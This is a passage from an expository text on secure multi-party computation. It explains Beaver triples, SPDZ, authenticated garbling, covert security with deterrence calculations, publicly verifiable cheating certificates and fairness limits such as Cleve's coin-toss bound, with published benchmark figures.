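The parties can add shared values without communicating, and the tags stay valid. If y = 8, its tag is 37 × 8 = 296, which is 94 mod 101. Each party adds its share of x to its share of y, then does the same with its shares of the two tags. The parties now hold shares of the sum, 13, and of its tag, 84 + 94 = 178, which is 77 mod 101. The tag is valid because 37 × 13 is also 77 mod 101.

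Multiplying the two tags would not work, because the result would contain the key twice. The parties instead use a method that Donald Beaver published in 1991. Beforehand, they prepare a triple of shared and tagged values a, b and c, where a and b are random and c = ab. They then open the differences d = x − a and e = y − b and use the identity

$$xy = (a+d)(b+e) = c + db + ea + de$$

Suppose the triple is 60, 33 and 61. The differences are 46 and 76, and the four terms on the right are 61, 3, 15 and 62. They add up to 141, which is 40 modulo 101, and 40 is 5 × 8. Since d and e are public, the parties only have to add shared values and multiply them by public numbers, so they can compute the new tag in the same way. The opened differences reveal nothing about x and y because a and b are random. A second multiplication needs a new triple, since reusing a for another value x′ would reveal x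 − x′.

A cheater can also spoil a triple during its preparation, so that c = ab + Δ. The tags don't expose this, because the wrong c can have a valid tag. The parties therefore sacrifice a second triple, f, g and h, to check the first. They pick a random number t, open ta − f and b − g, and compute

$$tc - h - (b-g)f - (ta-f)g - (b-g)(ta-f)$$

If both triples are correct, this is zero. If the first is off by Δ and the second by Δ′, it equals tΔ − Δ′. With errors of 3 and 6, for example, the cheater escapes detection only if t happens to be 2. The opened differences connect the two triples, so the parties discard the second one, and each multiplication uses up two triples.

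This check needs a large prime. If the parties compute on single bits, t can only be 0 or 1, and a cheater passes half the time. Protocols for bits often sort their triples into buckets instead, much as Lindell and Riva do with garbled circuits.

Tags also need adjusting for arithmetic modulo a power of two, which processors use naturally. Mod 16, adding 8 to x changes the tag by 8α, which is 0 if α is even and 8 if α is odd. A cheater can therefore guess the change in the tag half the time. De Viti and colleagues explain that protocols such as SPDZ2k lengthen the values and the key by s bits, which reduces the chance of a successful forgery to 2<sup>-s</sup>.

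### Doing the expensive part in advance

SPDZ makes its triples with a form of encryption that lets the parties add ciphertexts and multiply them once. Damgård and colleagues tested it with three machines on a local network and a 64-bit prime. Preparing a multiplication took about 13 milliseconds, and carrying it out took 0.05 milliseconds. Multiplying two 128 × 128 matrices by the schoolbook method takes 2.1 million multiplications. At those speeds, this would take over seven and a half hours of preparation, then less than two minutes once the inputs are known.

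Triples don't depend on the inputs or the function, so the parties can make them overnight if they know roughly how many they will need. This doesn't reduce the total work, and a service that is busy all day still has to do all of it. The online phase is statistically secure, but the preparation relies on encryption, so the protocol as a whole is only computationally secure.

Later versions mostly speed up the preparation. MASCOT makes triples with oblivious transfer, while LowGear uses a simpler kind of encryption. De Viti and colleagues tested protocols that protect against malicious adversaries without needing an honest majority. LowGear was fastest at multiplying matrices of this size, while SPDZ2k and MASCOT were fastest at a task with far fewer multiplications.

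### One garbled circuit instead of dozens

Tags can also protect garbled circuits. Cut-and-choose needs about 40 circuits because the evaluator cannot tell whether the maker has garbled a gate correctly. For example, the maker could replace an AND gate with an OR gate (lecture notes *Authenticated Garbling*, Heath, 2025). But the evaluator decrypts only one row of each gate, so checking that row is enough.

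If firm 1 still made the table alone, this check would leave room for a selective-failure attack, in which firm 1 spoils only the rows for a 0 in firm 2's bid. Wang, Ranellucci and Katz (2017), in *Authenticated Garbling and Efficient Maliciously Secure Two-Party Computation*, prevent this by having the firms make the table together:

1. The firms prepare a random mask bit for every wire that carries an input or leaves an AND gate. Each holds a tagged share of the mask, and neither knows the mask itself. A mask of 1 flips the real bit on the wire.
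2. They also prepare tagged shares of the AND of each gate's two input masks. These are triples for bits, and they let the firms compute shares of all four rows of the table.
3. Firm 1 sends its encrypted shares of the rows. In each row, its share of the masked output bit carries a tag that only firm 2 can check.
4. Firm 2 decrypts the row that matches the masked bits it sees, checks the tag, adds its own share and moves on to the next gate. It stops if the tag is wrong.

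If firm 1 spoils one of a gate's four rows, firm 2 uses that row with probability 1/4, whatever the two bids are, so firm 1 learns nothing from seeing firm 2 stop. Firm 1 would have to guess firm 2's key to change a result without being noticed.

Wang and colleagues timed the protocol on two Amazon servers in a local network, with an error of at most 2<sup>-40</sup>. The table lists the times in milliseconds for one run of AES encryption and one of the hash function SHA-256.

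| | AES | SHA-256 |
|---|---|---|
| Preparation before the function is known | 10.9 | 96 |
| Preparation once the function is known | 4.78 | 51.7 |
| Online, with the inputs | 0.93 | 9.3 |
| Authenticated garbling, total | 16.61 | 157 |
| Cut-and-choose, total | 42 | 434 |
| Semi-honest garbled circuit, total | 2.1 | 9.6 |

The maliciously secure protocol took 7.9 times as long as the semi-honest one for AES and 16 times as long for SHA-256. When 1,024 runs shared the preparation, the factors fell to 3.2 and 8.8. These times exclude an initial exchange of about 20 milliseconds that sets up the oblivious transfers. If the semi-honest protocol needs the same exchange, including it in both times reduces the factor for a single AES run to about 1.7.

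Wang (2018) reports in *A New Paradigm for Practical Maliciously Secure Multi-Party Computation* that an improved version is essentially as efficient as the best semi-honest protocol "in the preprocessing model". In the 2017 test, however, about two thirds of the time for AES went on preparation that this comparison treats as already done.

### How the overhead fell to almost nothing with an honest majority

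Parties with an honest majority don't need tags from the start. In Damgård and Nielsen's method, described earlier, the parties multiply Shamir shares and use a prepared random value to reduce the degree. Yehuda Lindell and Ariel Nof observed in 2017 that this semi-honest method already keeps the values private from malicious parties. A cheater can only add an error of its choice to a product, so it is enough for the parties to check the products before they open the output.

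Lindell and Nof's protocol checked multiplications with triples and needed seven times the communication of the semi-honest method. In 2018 two groups, one led by Koji Chida, reduced this to double. Chida's group carried out each multiplication a second time on values multiplied by a secret random number, and the second result works like a tag. In 2020 Elette Boyle and colleagues, and separately Vipul Goyal and Yifan Song, reached a factor of 1 + o(1), where o(1) is the extra communication per multiplication, which shrinks towards zero as the computation grows.

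Goyal and Song's check combines all N products into one equation. If z<sub>i</sub> is supposed to be x<sub>i</sub>y<sub>i</sub>, the parties pick a random r and test whether

$$\sum_{i=1}^{N} r^{\,i-1}x_i\,y_i = \sum_{i=1}^{N} r^{\,i-1}z_i$$

If any product is false, the two sides differ for all but at most N − 1 values of r. Testing the equation directly would take another N multiplications, but Damgård and Nielsen's method can compute a sum of products with only as much communication as one multiplication. The parties can therefore split the sum in half, compute one half's total, and merge the two halves into one test half as long. For a million products, 20 steps leave one product to check.

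Ignoring constant factors, the check takes roughly n log N + n numbers per party. For three parties and a million multiplications, that is about 63 numbers, compared with four million for the multiplications. But if the circuit has only seven multiplications, as in a comparison of two seven-bit bids, the check adds about 40%. The factor also covers only communication, not the additional local computing or the extra rounds, whose number grows with log N in Goyal and Song's version. It assumes a large field, so computing on bits takes extra measures.

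The baseline has changed too. The original Damgård–Nielsen method sends six numbers per party for each multiplication. The best version now sends four, or two if the parties generate some of their random shares from short common seeds. A protocol with a factor of 1 over the newer method therefore sends less data than one with the same factor over the original.

### Measurements from 2025 and 2026

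Recent tests of protocols that don't assume an honest majority show a larger difference. *Privacy-Preserving Robustness Verification for Neural Networks* (2026) checks whether small changes to an input could change a neural network's answer, while keeping the data private. For a network that recognises handwritten digits, the test ran the same algorithm between two parties under two protocols from the MP-SPDZ framework, both of which calculate modulo a power of two. Switching from the semi-honest Semi2k to the maliciously secure SPDZ2k raised the online time from 183 to 586 seconds, a factor of 3.2, and communication from 1.26 to 10.88 terabytes, a factor of almost nine.

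The paper's own semi-honest protocol, designed for this task, took 4.3 seconds and used 113 megabytes. Using a specialised protocol therefore made far more difference than the choice of which adversary to defend against. The two decisions aren't independent, though, because nobody has yet built a version of the specialised protocol that is secure against malicious adversaries.

*Trusted Hardware Acceleration for Malicious-Secure Function Secret Sharing* (2026) compares semi-honest and malicious security for private inference, where a client gets a language model's answer without showing its query to the model's owner. It adds a trusted hardware module to each machine. Malicious security with abort took 2.46 to 3.51 times as long as the semi-honest version on a local network and 1.86 to 2.01 times as long on a wide-area network. The wide-area factor is probably smaller because both versions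 spend more time there waiting for messages. One query to BERT-Base, a small language model from 2018, took 3.83 seconds on the local network, or 2.7 times the semi-honest time. Under a less favourable assumption about how long matrix multiplication takes, the factor is 3.8. As with the trusted modules that reduce the number of replicas, the guarantee depends on nobody breaking the hardware.

A malicious protocol can be faster than a semi-honest one. De Viti and colleagues tested garbled circuits for two semi-honest parties against a malicious protocol for three parties, at most one of them corrupted, on the task of comparing two lists of integers. Each test used one core of the machines' 3.6 GHz processors. Garbled circuits, which turn each bit into a 128-bit string, were faster on a fast network, but the malicious protocol was faster at lower bandwidth. For sorting 1,024 numbers, the slower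 malicious protocols with an honest majority took about 35 times as long as the fastest. These times include preparation, which they didn't measure separately.

So a factor of two to four is a fair first guess for a large computation without an honest majority, but a poor basis for planning. *A Graph-Based Analysis of Comparability, Scale, and Attribution in Private Transformer Inference* (2026) notes that published times for private inference sometimes cover the whole run and sometimes only the online phase. Some systems also use a helper that must not collude with anyone, so two systems with equal overhead can offer different protection. Every factor here is relative to semi-honest computation, which is already far slower than computing without any protection.

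### Choosing a protocol

Many systems still provide only semi-honest security. In 2008 Danish farmers traded sugar-beet contracts in an auction that three servers computed on secret shares. In 2019 researchers at Google described a protocol that the company used with advertisers to compute the total spending of people who had seen an advertisement. Both protocols protect only against semi-honest parties. Most research systems for private inference also assume semi-honest parties, and *Private Transformer Inference in MLaaS* (2025) explains that this assumption suits parties who already partly trust each other. Such parties usually have contracts and reputations to lose. De Viti and colleagues name overhead, especially from malicious security, as one of two main obstacles to wider use.

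Contracts are a weak substitute for malicious security if cheating leaves no trace, as with a wrongly garbled gate. Malicious security is easier to justify when one successful cheat would do great damage. Companies that split cryptocurrency keys among several machines use maliciously secure protocols such as CGGMP because a thief needs to succeed only once. *MOZAIK* (2026), a prototype that classifies heartbeats from wearable devices, also uses malicious security with abort. It runs on three servers with a 10 Gbit/s connection, assumes that at most one is corrupted, and is designed to return each result within ten seconds.

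The distance between the parties also affects running time. In SPDZ and in protocols based on Shamir shares, the parties need a new round of messages for every layer of multiplications that depends on the previous one. Wang and colleagues put the depth of an AES circuit at about 50 layers. Those rounds add 25 milliseconds on a local network, at half a millisecond each, and 2.5 seconds between continents, at 50 milliseconds each. Garbled circuits need the same few rounds however deep the circuit is.

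The table compares the main ways to withstand malicious parties.

| Technique | Majority assumed | Rounds | Dominant cost | Guarantee |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Zero-knowledge proof with every message | None | Those of the original protocol, plus the proofs | Proofs about the protocol's code | Security with abort |
| Cut-and-choose, two parties | None | Constant | About 40 garbled circuits for a single run | Security with abort |
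| Authenticated garbling | None | Constant | Preparing tagged random bits | Security with abort |
| SPDZ | None | Grow with circuit depth | Preparing triples | Security with abort |
| Shamir shares, products checked at the end | More than half honest | Grow with circuit depth, plus the check | Messages for each multiplication | Security with abort |
| Ben-Or and colleagues' protocol | More than two thirds honest | Grow with circuit depth | Checking and correcting shares | Guaranteed output delivery |

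## Accepting a known chance of catching a cheat

Most maliciously secure protocols aim for an error of at most 2<sup>-40</sup>, which is small enough to stop a cheater who loses nothing by trying. But if firm 1 would lose customers or face a lawsuit when exposed, a 50% chance of exposure may be enough to keep it honest, and firm 2 can then do much less checking. Aumann and Lindell built the covert model on this idea, with companies, politicians and diplomats in mind.

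### Two definitions that failed

Aumann and Lindell first considered requiring security only against covert adversaries, defined as those whose messages no efficient program can tell from an honest party's. One problem is that the honest parties may fail to detect a difference that exists. Suppose the protocol asks for a fair random bit and a cheater sends 1 twice as often as 0. Honest parties send 1 half the time, so a 1 in a single run doesn't prove cheating. The honest parties may also lack an efficient test for the difference, and if the designer writes a test into the protocol, the cheater can work around it. The definition also excludes some adversaries who accept a small risk of being caught. An adversary that reads everybody's inputs in every run, and gives itself away once in a million runs, might not count as covert, so the protocol would not have to withstand it.

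The second attempt made detection part of the protocol. An honest party who finds evidence outputs "party i has cheated", and the protocol must catch any cheating adversary with probability at least ε, the deterrence factor. But an adversary might follow the instructions 99 times out of 100 and cheat once. Nobody can catch it in the honest runs, so the overall chance of catching it is at most 1%, and no protocol could meet the definition with ε = 1/2.

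The final definition ties detection to the probability of cheating. With ε = 1/2, the honest parties must catch that same adversary in at least 0.5% of all runs. Formally, for every efficient adversary there must be a simulator such that, for every efficient program D that tries to tell the ideal world from the real one,

$$\Pr[\text{honest parties all name the same cheater}] \ge \varepsilon\,\bigl|\Pr[D(\mathrm{IDEAL})=1]-\Pr[D(\mathrm{REAL})=1]\bigr|-\mu(\kappa)$$

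where μ(κ) is negligibly small. The difference between the bars measures how far the attack achieves something that would be impossible with a trusted party, and only that counts as cheating. A party that takes its coins from a good pseudorandom generator has not cheated. The definition covers all efficient adversaries, including those that don't mind exposure, but for them it promises only detection.

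The protocol must also practically never accuse an honest party. The honest parties must agree on who cheated, because otherwise they cannot punish anyone.

### What a caught cheater may keep

The formula is the weakest of three variants because it lets the chance of catching a cheat depend on the honest party's data. In the selective-failure attack described earlier, firm 2 detects the cheating only if the last digit of its bid is 0, and firm 1 learns that digit either way.

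The other two variants add a "cheat" instruction to the ideal world. To cheat, the adversary must send it before learning anything. In the middle variant, the trusted party responds by giving the adversary all the honest parties' inputs. With probability ε it then tells the honest parties who cheated, and otherwise it lets the adversary choose their outputs. In the strong variant, the adversary gets the inputs only if it escapes detection. Aumann and Lindell compare the middle variant to letting bank robbers keep the money when the police catch them.

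| Variant | When the adversary decides to cheat | What it may have learned when caught |
|---|---|---|
| Failed simulation | At any time, even depending on honest inputs | Whatever the attack revealed |
| Explicit cheat | Before it learns anything | All honest inputs |
| Strong explicit cheat | Before it learns anything | Nothing |

With ε = 1, the strong variant is the same as malicious security with abort, but the middle variant still lets an adversary read every input if it accepts being caught. Nargis and Hasan report in *Covert Adaptive Adversary Model* that protocol designers aim for the strong variant and usually mean that variant by "covert".

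The 2007 paper also states, incorrectly, that covert security implies semi-honest security. The AND protocol from the first section is a counterexample. It has malicious security, which implies covert security for any ε, but it does not have semi-honest security. The claim holds for augmented semi-honest parties, which is how Nargis and Hasan state it.

### Two circuits, one opened

Aumann and Lindell's protocol is a small version of cut-and-choose:

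1. Firm 2 splits each bit of its bid into random parts and obtains the matching keys for two circuits by oblivious transfer.
2. Firm 1 garbles the agreed circuit twice and sends both versions, with commitments to the keys for its own bits.
3. Firm 2 picks one circuit at random, and firm 1 reveals all the keys for it.
4. Firm 2 checks the circuit, the commitments and the keys from step 1. If anything is wrong, or if firm 1 does not answer, it outputs "firm 1 cheated".
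5. Otherwise, firm 1 opens its commitments to the keys for its real bid in the other circuit, and firm 2 evaluates that circuit.

If one circuit is bad, firm 2 opens it with probability 1/2. If the firm opens the good one instead, the cheating succeeds, because there is no majority of good circuits to correct the result.

In the weakest variant, firm 2 doesn't split its bits, and the protocol takes about twice the work and bandwidth of a semi-honest garbled circuit. The middle variant splits each bit into two parts, and its ε is only 1/4. For the strong variant, the 2010 version of the paper gives a general formula for ℓ circuits, of which firm 2 opens all but one, and m parts per bit:

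$$\varepsilon=\Bigl(1-\frac{1}{\ell}\Bigr)\bigl(1-2^{1-m}\bigr)$$

The first factor is the chance of opening a single bad circuit, and the second limits selective-failure attacks. With three circuits and three parts, the chance of catching a cheat is 2/3 × 3/4 = 1/2, and with ten of each it is just under 9/10. At the time, the comparable malicious protocol needed 680 circuits.

In *Efficient Two Party and Multi Party Computation against Covert Adversaries*, Goyal, Mohassel and Smith reduced the communication and extended the approach to larger groups. Firm 1 generates each circuit from a short random seed and at first sends only a hash of the circuit. It then reveals the seeds for the opened circuits so that firm 2 can rebuild and check them. Firm 1 therefore has to send only the evaluated circuit in full.

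Step 4 treats silence as cheating because firm 1 could otherwise make one bad circuit and stop responding whenever firm 2 asked to open it. Firm 1 would succeed half the time, and firm 2 would never catch it. An honest firm's computer might also crash at that moment, but Aumann and Lindell argue that a firm can save its state to disk before every message and resume after a restart. If the parties don't want to rely on this, firm 2 can collect the keys by oblivious transfer, so that firm 1 has to answer or quit without knowing which circuit firm 2 chose.

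A protocol that opens all but one circuit needs many circuits to reach a high ε, because a single bad circuit among ℓ goes undetected with probability 1/ℓ. Lindell's later protocol, which lets the evaluator recover from conflicting answers, gives ε = 1 − 2<sup>1−s</sup> for s circuits. The exponent is 1 − s rather than −s because the evaluator might open every circuit and have none left to evaluate, a possibility that matters when s is small.

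| Deterrence factor of at least | Circuits if all but one are opened | Circuits in Lindell's protocol |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 2 | 2 |
| 0.9 | 10 | 5 |
| 0.99 | 100 | 8 |
| 0.999 | 1,000 | 11 |

The middle column applies when there are enough parts per bit to make the second factor negligible. Lindell's protocol also requires its second, smaller computation, so the simpler method is still attractive for ε = 1/2.

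### How strong the deterrent must be

Let G be what firm 1 gains from successful cheating and L what it loses from exposure, both compared with behaving honestly. Cheating pays on average when (1 − ε)G > εL, so deterring it takes

$$\varepsilon > \frac{G}{G+L}$$

In 2012 Asharov and Orlandi, in *Calling out Cheaters*, derived the same condition.

Suppose firm 1 would gain 1 million by cheating undetected and lose 10 million if caught. To make cheating unprofitable on average, ε must exceed 1/11, or about 9%. With ε = 1/2, each attempt costs firm 1 an average of 4.5 million, so three circuits are plenty.

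Suppose a much larger licence is for sale, and firm 1 could gain 990 million by cheating, with the same possible loss. The threshold rises to 99%. With ε = 1/2, each attempt would earn an average of 490 million. With Lindell's eight circuits, it would lose about 2 million on average. But if firm 2 has underestimated G, and it is really 2 billion, each attempt would earn an average of almost 6 million, and firm 2 would need a ninth circuit to make cheating unprofitable again. Once G is large, doubling it adds only about one circuit, so the extra computation is less of a problem than having to guess what a rival has to gain and lose.

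These calculations assume the strong variant. If a caught cheater keeps everything it has learned, and the information is worth as much after exposure, cheating is profitable whenever G > εL, so no value of ε can deter a firm whose gain G exceeds its loss L.

A cheater goes undetected through k attempts with probability (1 − ε)<sup>k</sup>. For ten attempts, that is about 0.1% if ε = 50% and 35% if ε = 10%. With ε = 10%, the probability falls below 1% only after 44 attempts. A cheater who keeps trying succeeds an average of (1 − ε)/ε times before being caught, which is once for ε = 50% and nine times for ε = 10%. Repetition does not change the threshold for deterrence, but a victim who has set ε too low may lose a lot of data before detecting the cheating.

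### Evidence for a judge

If only firm 2 learns that firm 1 cheated, L may be small. Asharov and Orlandi describe a powerful company that cheats a private citizen, who cannot prove it to anyone else. They propose covert security with public verifiability, in which a party that detects cheating also obtains a certificate that any third party can check.

Signing every message doesn't guarantee usable proof of cheating. A cheater can stop responding when it sees which circuit the other party wants to open, which looks suspicious but leaves no signed proof. Publishing the evidence can also harm the victim. In one of Asharov and Orlandi's examples, Alice sends Bob her encrypted input and later an encrypted challenge under the same key. To prove that Bob cheated in his answer, she has to publish her secret key, which lets Bob decrypt her input. A dishonest Alice might also find a different secret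 key that makes an honest Bob's signed messages look like cheating.

Asharov and Orlandi solve this with signed oblivious transfer. For each circuit that firm 2 might leave closed, firm 1 prepares a message containing the keys to all the others. Firm 2 picks one message and receives it with firm 1's signature on both the message and its number. Firm 1 does not learn which message firm 2 picked, so it cannot quit selectively. The signature has to cover the number because firm 1 could otherwise supply the same harmless message for every number, and firm 2 could not prove that it had asked for a different one.

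If firm 2 finds an error, the certificate consists of the faulty circuit, opening or key, with firm 1's signatures. A judge looks up firm 1's registered public key and repeats the check. The certificate reveals nothing about firm 2's bid, and firm 2 cannot frame an honest firm 1 without forging a signature. These details are easy to get wrong. The full version of *Calling out Cheaters* (2012) corrects a technical problem in the original's section on signed oblivious transfer.

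Fewer circuits can be enough to deter cheating if exposure is public. If G is 4 million and private exposure costs firm 1 only 1 million, ε must exceed 80%, which takes six circuits when firm 2 opens all but one. If public exposure costs firm 1 12 million, ε only has to exceed 25%, and two circuits are enough. Asharov and Orlandi believe that even a small ε will discourage any attempt to cheat when exposure is public, but this is a guess about courts and reputations, and their proofs cannot support it.

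*Public Verifiability in the Covert Model (Almost) for Free* (Kolesnikov and Malozemoff, 2015) reduced the overhead of the certificates by adapting signed oblivious transfer to a technique that turns a few slow transfers into many fast ones. In 2019 Cheng Hong and colleagues avoided signed oblivious transfer and reported an overhead of 20–40% over semi-honest protocols for ε = 1/2. In the 2017 test of authenticated garbling, malicious security took 3.2 to 7.9 times as long as a semi-honest protocol for AES. The tests are not directly comparable, but covert security still seems to add considerably less overhead. *Efficient compiler to covert security with public verifiability* shows how to convert semi-honest protocols for several parties into covertly secure ones that let outsiders identify the cheaters.

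Certificates also make automatic fines possible. In 2019 Ruiyu Zhu, Changchang Ding and Yan Huang combined them with deposits on a blockchain, where a program checks the certificate and takes the cheater's deposit. If the deposit is the only penalty, it must exceed G(1 − ε)/ε, which equals the gain from cheating when ε = 1/2 and a ninth of that gain when ε = 0.9. In the example of the larger licence, firm 1 would have to deposit more than 990 million in the first case and more than 110 million in the second.

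### Cheaters with nothing to lose

The original covert model assumes that the adversary chooses which parties to corrupt before the run. In 2024 Nargis and Hasan extended it to adaptive adversaries, who can corrupt more parties after seeing the output or even after the run ends. The adversary must still decide whether to cheat before seeing any output. Nargis and Hasan prove that security in the new model implies security in the original one, but not the reverse, assuming a suitable kind of encryption exists. They also show that designers can combine protocols that meet the definition if the protocols run one after another.

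The definition is useful, but deterrence works poorly against many adaptive adversaries. An intruder who breaks into firm 1's computer during the run and cheats in its name loses nothing when firm 2 publishes a certificate, because the certificate exposes firm 1. Its main use is then to help investigators decide which firm's systems to search. Exposure also does little to deter a firm that is about to close, or one that never expects to deal again with anyone who might hear about the case. And if a single success is worth more than any penalty, as with the theft of a cryptocurrency signing key, only malicious security is enough.

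Punishment also requires registered keys, because without them a judge cannot connect a signature to a firm. A certificate is of little use against a firm in a country whose courts ignore it. If the parties accept crashes as an excuse for silence and use a protocol that lets firm 1 see which circuit it has to open, firm 1 can cheat successfully half the time and avoid punishment the other half by claiming that its computer crashed.

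## Deciding what happens when a party quits

When one party stops responding, the other cannot tell a crash from a refusal, but it still has to decide what to do next. Much depends on that decision in the coin toss by commitment described earlier. If Alice commits first, she knows the result as soon as Bob's bit arrives, while Bob has to wait for her to open her commitment.

Suppose Alice wants the result to be 1. Half the time it is, and she opens her commitment. Otherwise she refuses. If Bob then tosses a coin by himself, he gets a 1 half the time, so the final result is 1 with probability 1/2 + 1/4 = 3/4.

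Bob could count a refusal as a 0 instead. That works if he knows Alice wants a 1, for example because a 1 wins her a prize. But if she secretly wants a 0, she can get one every time by refusing. Bob could also end the run without a result. Security with abort allows this, but it lets Alice veto any result she dislikes.

### Why more rounds do not remove the bias

Cleve (1986) proved in *Limits on the Security of Coin Flips* that no two-party protocol solves this problem completely. In any r-round protocol where Alice and Bob always agree when both are honest, one of them can shift the probability of some result by at least 1/(8r + 2).

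The proof follows each party's fallback, the bit it would output if the other party quit now. In each round, Alice sends a message and Bob replies. Let a<sub>i</sub> be Alice's fallback if Bob quits in round i, and let b<sub>i</sub> be Bob's fallback if Alice quits just after her message in round i.

1. Before any messages, the fallbacks a<sub>1</sub> and b<sub>0</sub> are independent. If Bob's is a fair coin, they agree with probability 1/2. If it is not fair, Alice can bias the result by quitting at the start.
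2. After the last message, both parties hold the same bit, so they agree with probability 1.
3. Each message changes only the receiver's fallback. The 2r messages together raise the probability of agreement by 1/2, so at least one of them raises it by 1/(4r) or more.
4. Suppose this is Alice's message in round i, which changes Bob's fallback from b<sub>i−1</sub> to b<sub>i</sub>. Alice can compute a<sub>i</sub> before she sends it. If she wants a 1, she sends the message and then quits when a<sub>i</sub> = 1, and quits without sending it when a<sub>i</sub> = 0. If she wants a 0, she does the opposite.
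5. The success probabilities of these two strategies add up to

$$1+\Pr[a_i=b_i]-\Pr[a_i=b_{i-1}]\;\ge\;1+\frac{1}{4r}$$

so at least one strategy succeeds with probability 1/2 + 1/(8r) or more. If the decisive message is Bob's, he can do the same to Alice. Cleve averages over all 4r + 1 strategies of this kind, including quitting at the start, which gives the slightly smaller figure of 1/(8r + 2).

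In the coin toss by commitment, the chance that Bob's fallback matches Alice's result rises in a single step, when she opens her commitment. Before then, his fallback is a fresh coin toss, which matches her result half the time. Afterwards it always matches. This jump of 1/2 gives each of her two strategies a bias of 1/4, so she can get the outcome she wants with probability 3/4.

Stronger cryptography does not help, because the attacker only does an honest party's computations and chooses when to stop. Letting the parties sometimes disagree helps little, since a bias of ε/(4r + 1) is still possible if they agree with probability 1/2 + ε. The result also extends to larger groups, because each half of a group can act as one player. A bias of order 1/r remains possible whenever at least half of the parties may be malicious, as Beimel, Omri and Orlov note in *Protocols for Multiparty Coin Toss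 With Dishonest Majority*.

Limiting the bias to 2<sup>-40</sup>, the usual standard for statistical errors, would require at least 137 billion rounds. At half a millisecond per round, one coin toss would take more than two years.

### Hiding the round that matters

For over twenty years, the best protocol repeated the simple toss r times and took the majority. A party that quits can spoil about one of the r tosses, which matters only when the tosses are almost evenly split, so the bias is of order 1/√r. Halving the bias takes four times as many rounds.

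Moran, Naor and Segev (2009), in *An Optimally Fair Coin Toss*, reduced the bias to order 1/r. In the simplest version of their protocol, a trusted dealer picks a secret round i* at random from 1 to r. In every round before i*, Alice and Bob each receive an independent random bit. From round i* onwards, both receive the same bit, which is the result of the toss. If one party quits, the other outputs the bit it received in the previous round.

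Alice gains only if she quits in round i*, after seeing her bit and before Bob gets his. Before that round she has seen only meaningless bits, and after it Bob already has the result. Since she cannot recognise round i*, she quits in it with probability at most 1/r. Even then, Bob's old bit equals the result half the time, so the protocol differs from a fair toss by at most 1/(2r). Quitting at the first 0 comes very close to this limit. With ten rounds, it gives Alice a 1 about 55% of the time.

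The parties can replace the dealer with a computation that is secure only with abort. This computation gives each party shares of all the bits, with tags that expose tampering, and the parties then exchange one round's shares at a time. A party gains nothing by quitting during the setup, because its shares alone reveal no result. A refined version randomises who learns the result first, which roughly halves the bias to 1/(4r − c) for some constant c. With 100 rounds, the bias is about 0.25% if c is small, while Cleve's theorem rules out any bias below 0.12%.

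The setup requires oblivious transfer. An earlier result by Cleve and Russell Impagliazzo implies that protocols using commitments only as a black box cannot do better than order 1/√r. Moran and colleagues add that their method does not extend easily to larger groups, because colluding parties can simulate the protocol among themselves and guess the secret round fairly well.

### Four guarantees about the output

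A coin toss has no inputs to protect. For functions in general, cryptographers distinguish four guarantees, of which security with abort is the weakest and guaranteed output delivery the strongest. The other two are identifiable abort and fairness, and neither implies the other. With identifiable abort, the honest parties can identify a corrupted party if the protocol aborts, but that party may still get its output when they don't get theirs. Fairness prevents this but may leave the corrupted party unidentified.

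| Guarantee | What honest parties have after someone quits | Corrupted parties it can withstand, for every function |
|---|---|---|
| Security with abort | Possibly no output, although the quitter has seen its own | Any number |
| Identifiable abort | The same, but they agree on the name of a corrupted party | Any number, with broadcast |
| Fairness | Possibly no output, but then the quitter has none either | Fewer than half |
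| Guaranteed output delivery | The correct output | Fewer than half with broadcast, fewer than a third without broadcast or signatures |

An application without guaranteed output is less reliable. One bidder can stop an auction, for example, but if the protocol is fair, that bidder cannot first find out whether it is losing, so the others lose only time. Three parties without broadcast or signatures cannot guarantee output if one of them cheats, for the same reason that three generals could not agree on an attack. They can still have fairness, because they can arrange to give up together.

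Without fairness, a party that quits can keep information the others lack. In a contract signing, one firm might hold the other's signature without having given its own. Identifiable abort at least lets the honest parties exclude the quitter and start again. The 1987 compiler provides identifiable abort when the parties use broadcast, because everyone sees whose proof is missing or false. Identifiable abort adds little when there are two parties, since each already knows the other has stopped.

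Restarting the protocol after a party quits can make matters worse. Suppose five parties, three of them corrupted, toss a coin under identifiable abort and exclude whoever quits. Each time the result is not the bit they want, one corrupted party can quit to force another toss. They can do this three times before the two honest parties are left to toss alone, so they get the bit they want with probability 15/16. In an auction, the remaining colluding bidders could change their bids after seeing the first result. With plain abort, the honest parties do not know whom to exclude, so a single cheat can stop every run.

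An application in which only one party receives output does not need fairness. If only the seller of a licence learns who won, a bidder who quits can prevent a sale but cannot learn the result. A designer should check whether one recipient is enough before choosing anything more elaborate.

### Comparing bids fairly

*Complete Fairness in Secure Two-Party Computation* (Gordon, Hazay and colleagues, 2008) showed that two parties can compute some interesting functions with complete fairness, including the comparison of two bids. Cryptographers had long taken Cleve's theorem to rule this out.

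Suppose bids are whole millions from 1 to 100. The firms first run a setup that is secure with abort, then exchange shares in 100 steps. Firm 1 bids 40 and learns the answer in step 40, while firm 2 bids 55 and learns it in step 55. In all other steps, each firm sees a blank. If firm 1 quits after receiving its message in step k and firm 2 has no answer yet, firm 2 assumes that firm 1 bid k and works out the answer itself.

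If firm 1 quits in step 30, it has learned nothing, and firm 2 gets the answer for a bid of 30, which firm 1 could have entered anyway. If firm 1 quits in step 45, it already knows that its bid is not higher. Firm 2 compares 45 with its own bid of 55 and reaches the same conclusion. If firm 1 had bid 60, it would have learned in step 60 that its bid was higher, but firm 2 would have known this since step 55. Firm 1 can learn the answer before firm 2 only when firm 1's bid is not higher. If it quits at that point, firm 2 still concludes that firm 1's bid is not higher.

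The number of steps grows with the number of possible bids. If bids can be any whole number up to 100 million, the protocol would take 100 million steps, or about 14 hours at half a millisecond per step.

AND and OR also have fair protocols, but exclusive-or (XOR), which is 1 when two bits differ, does not. If it did, Alice and Bob could each enter a random bit and get a perfectly fair coin toss, which is impossible. Gordon and colleagues found that some functions containing XOR can still be computed fairly, though the number of rounds must grow with the security parameter.

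*Complete Characterization of Fairness in Secure Two-Party Computation of Boolean Functions*, by Asharov, Beimel and colleagues, later gave an exact test for whether a function has a fair protocol when its output is one bit that both parties receive. The test uses a table of the function's outputs, with a row for each input of party 1 and a column for each input of party 2. Assuming oblivious transfer, the function has a fair protocol exactly when the rows or the columns can be combined into all zeros or all ones, using weights that add up to 1 and may be negative.

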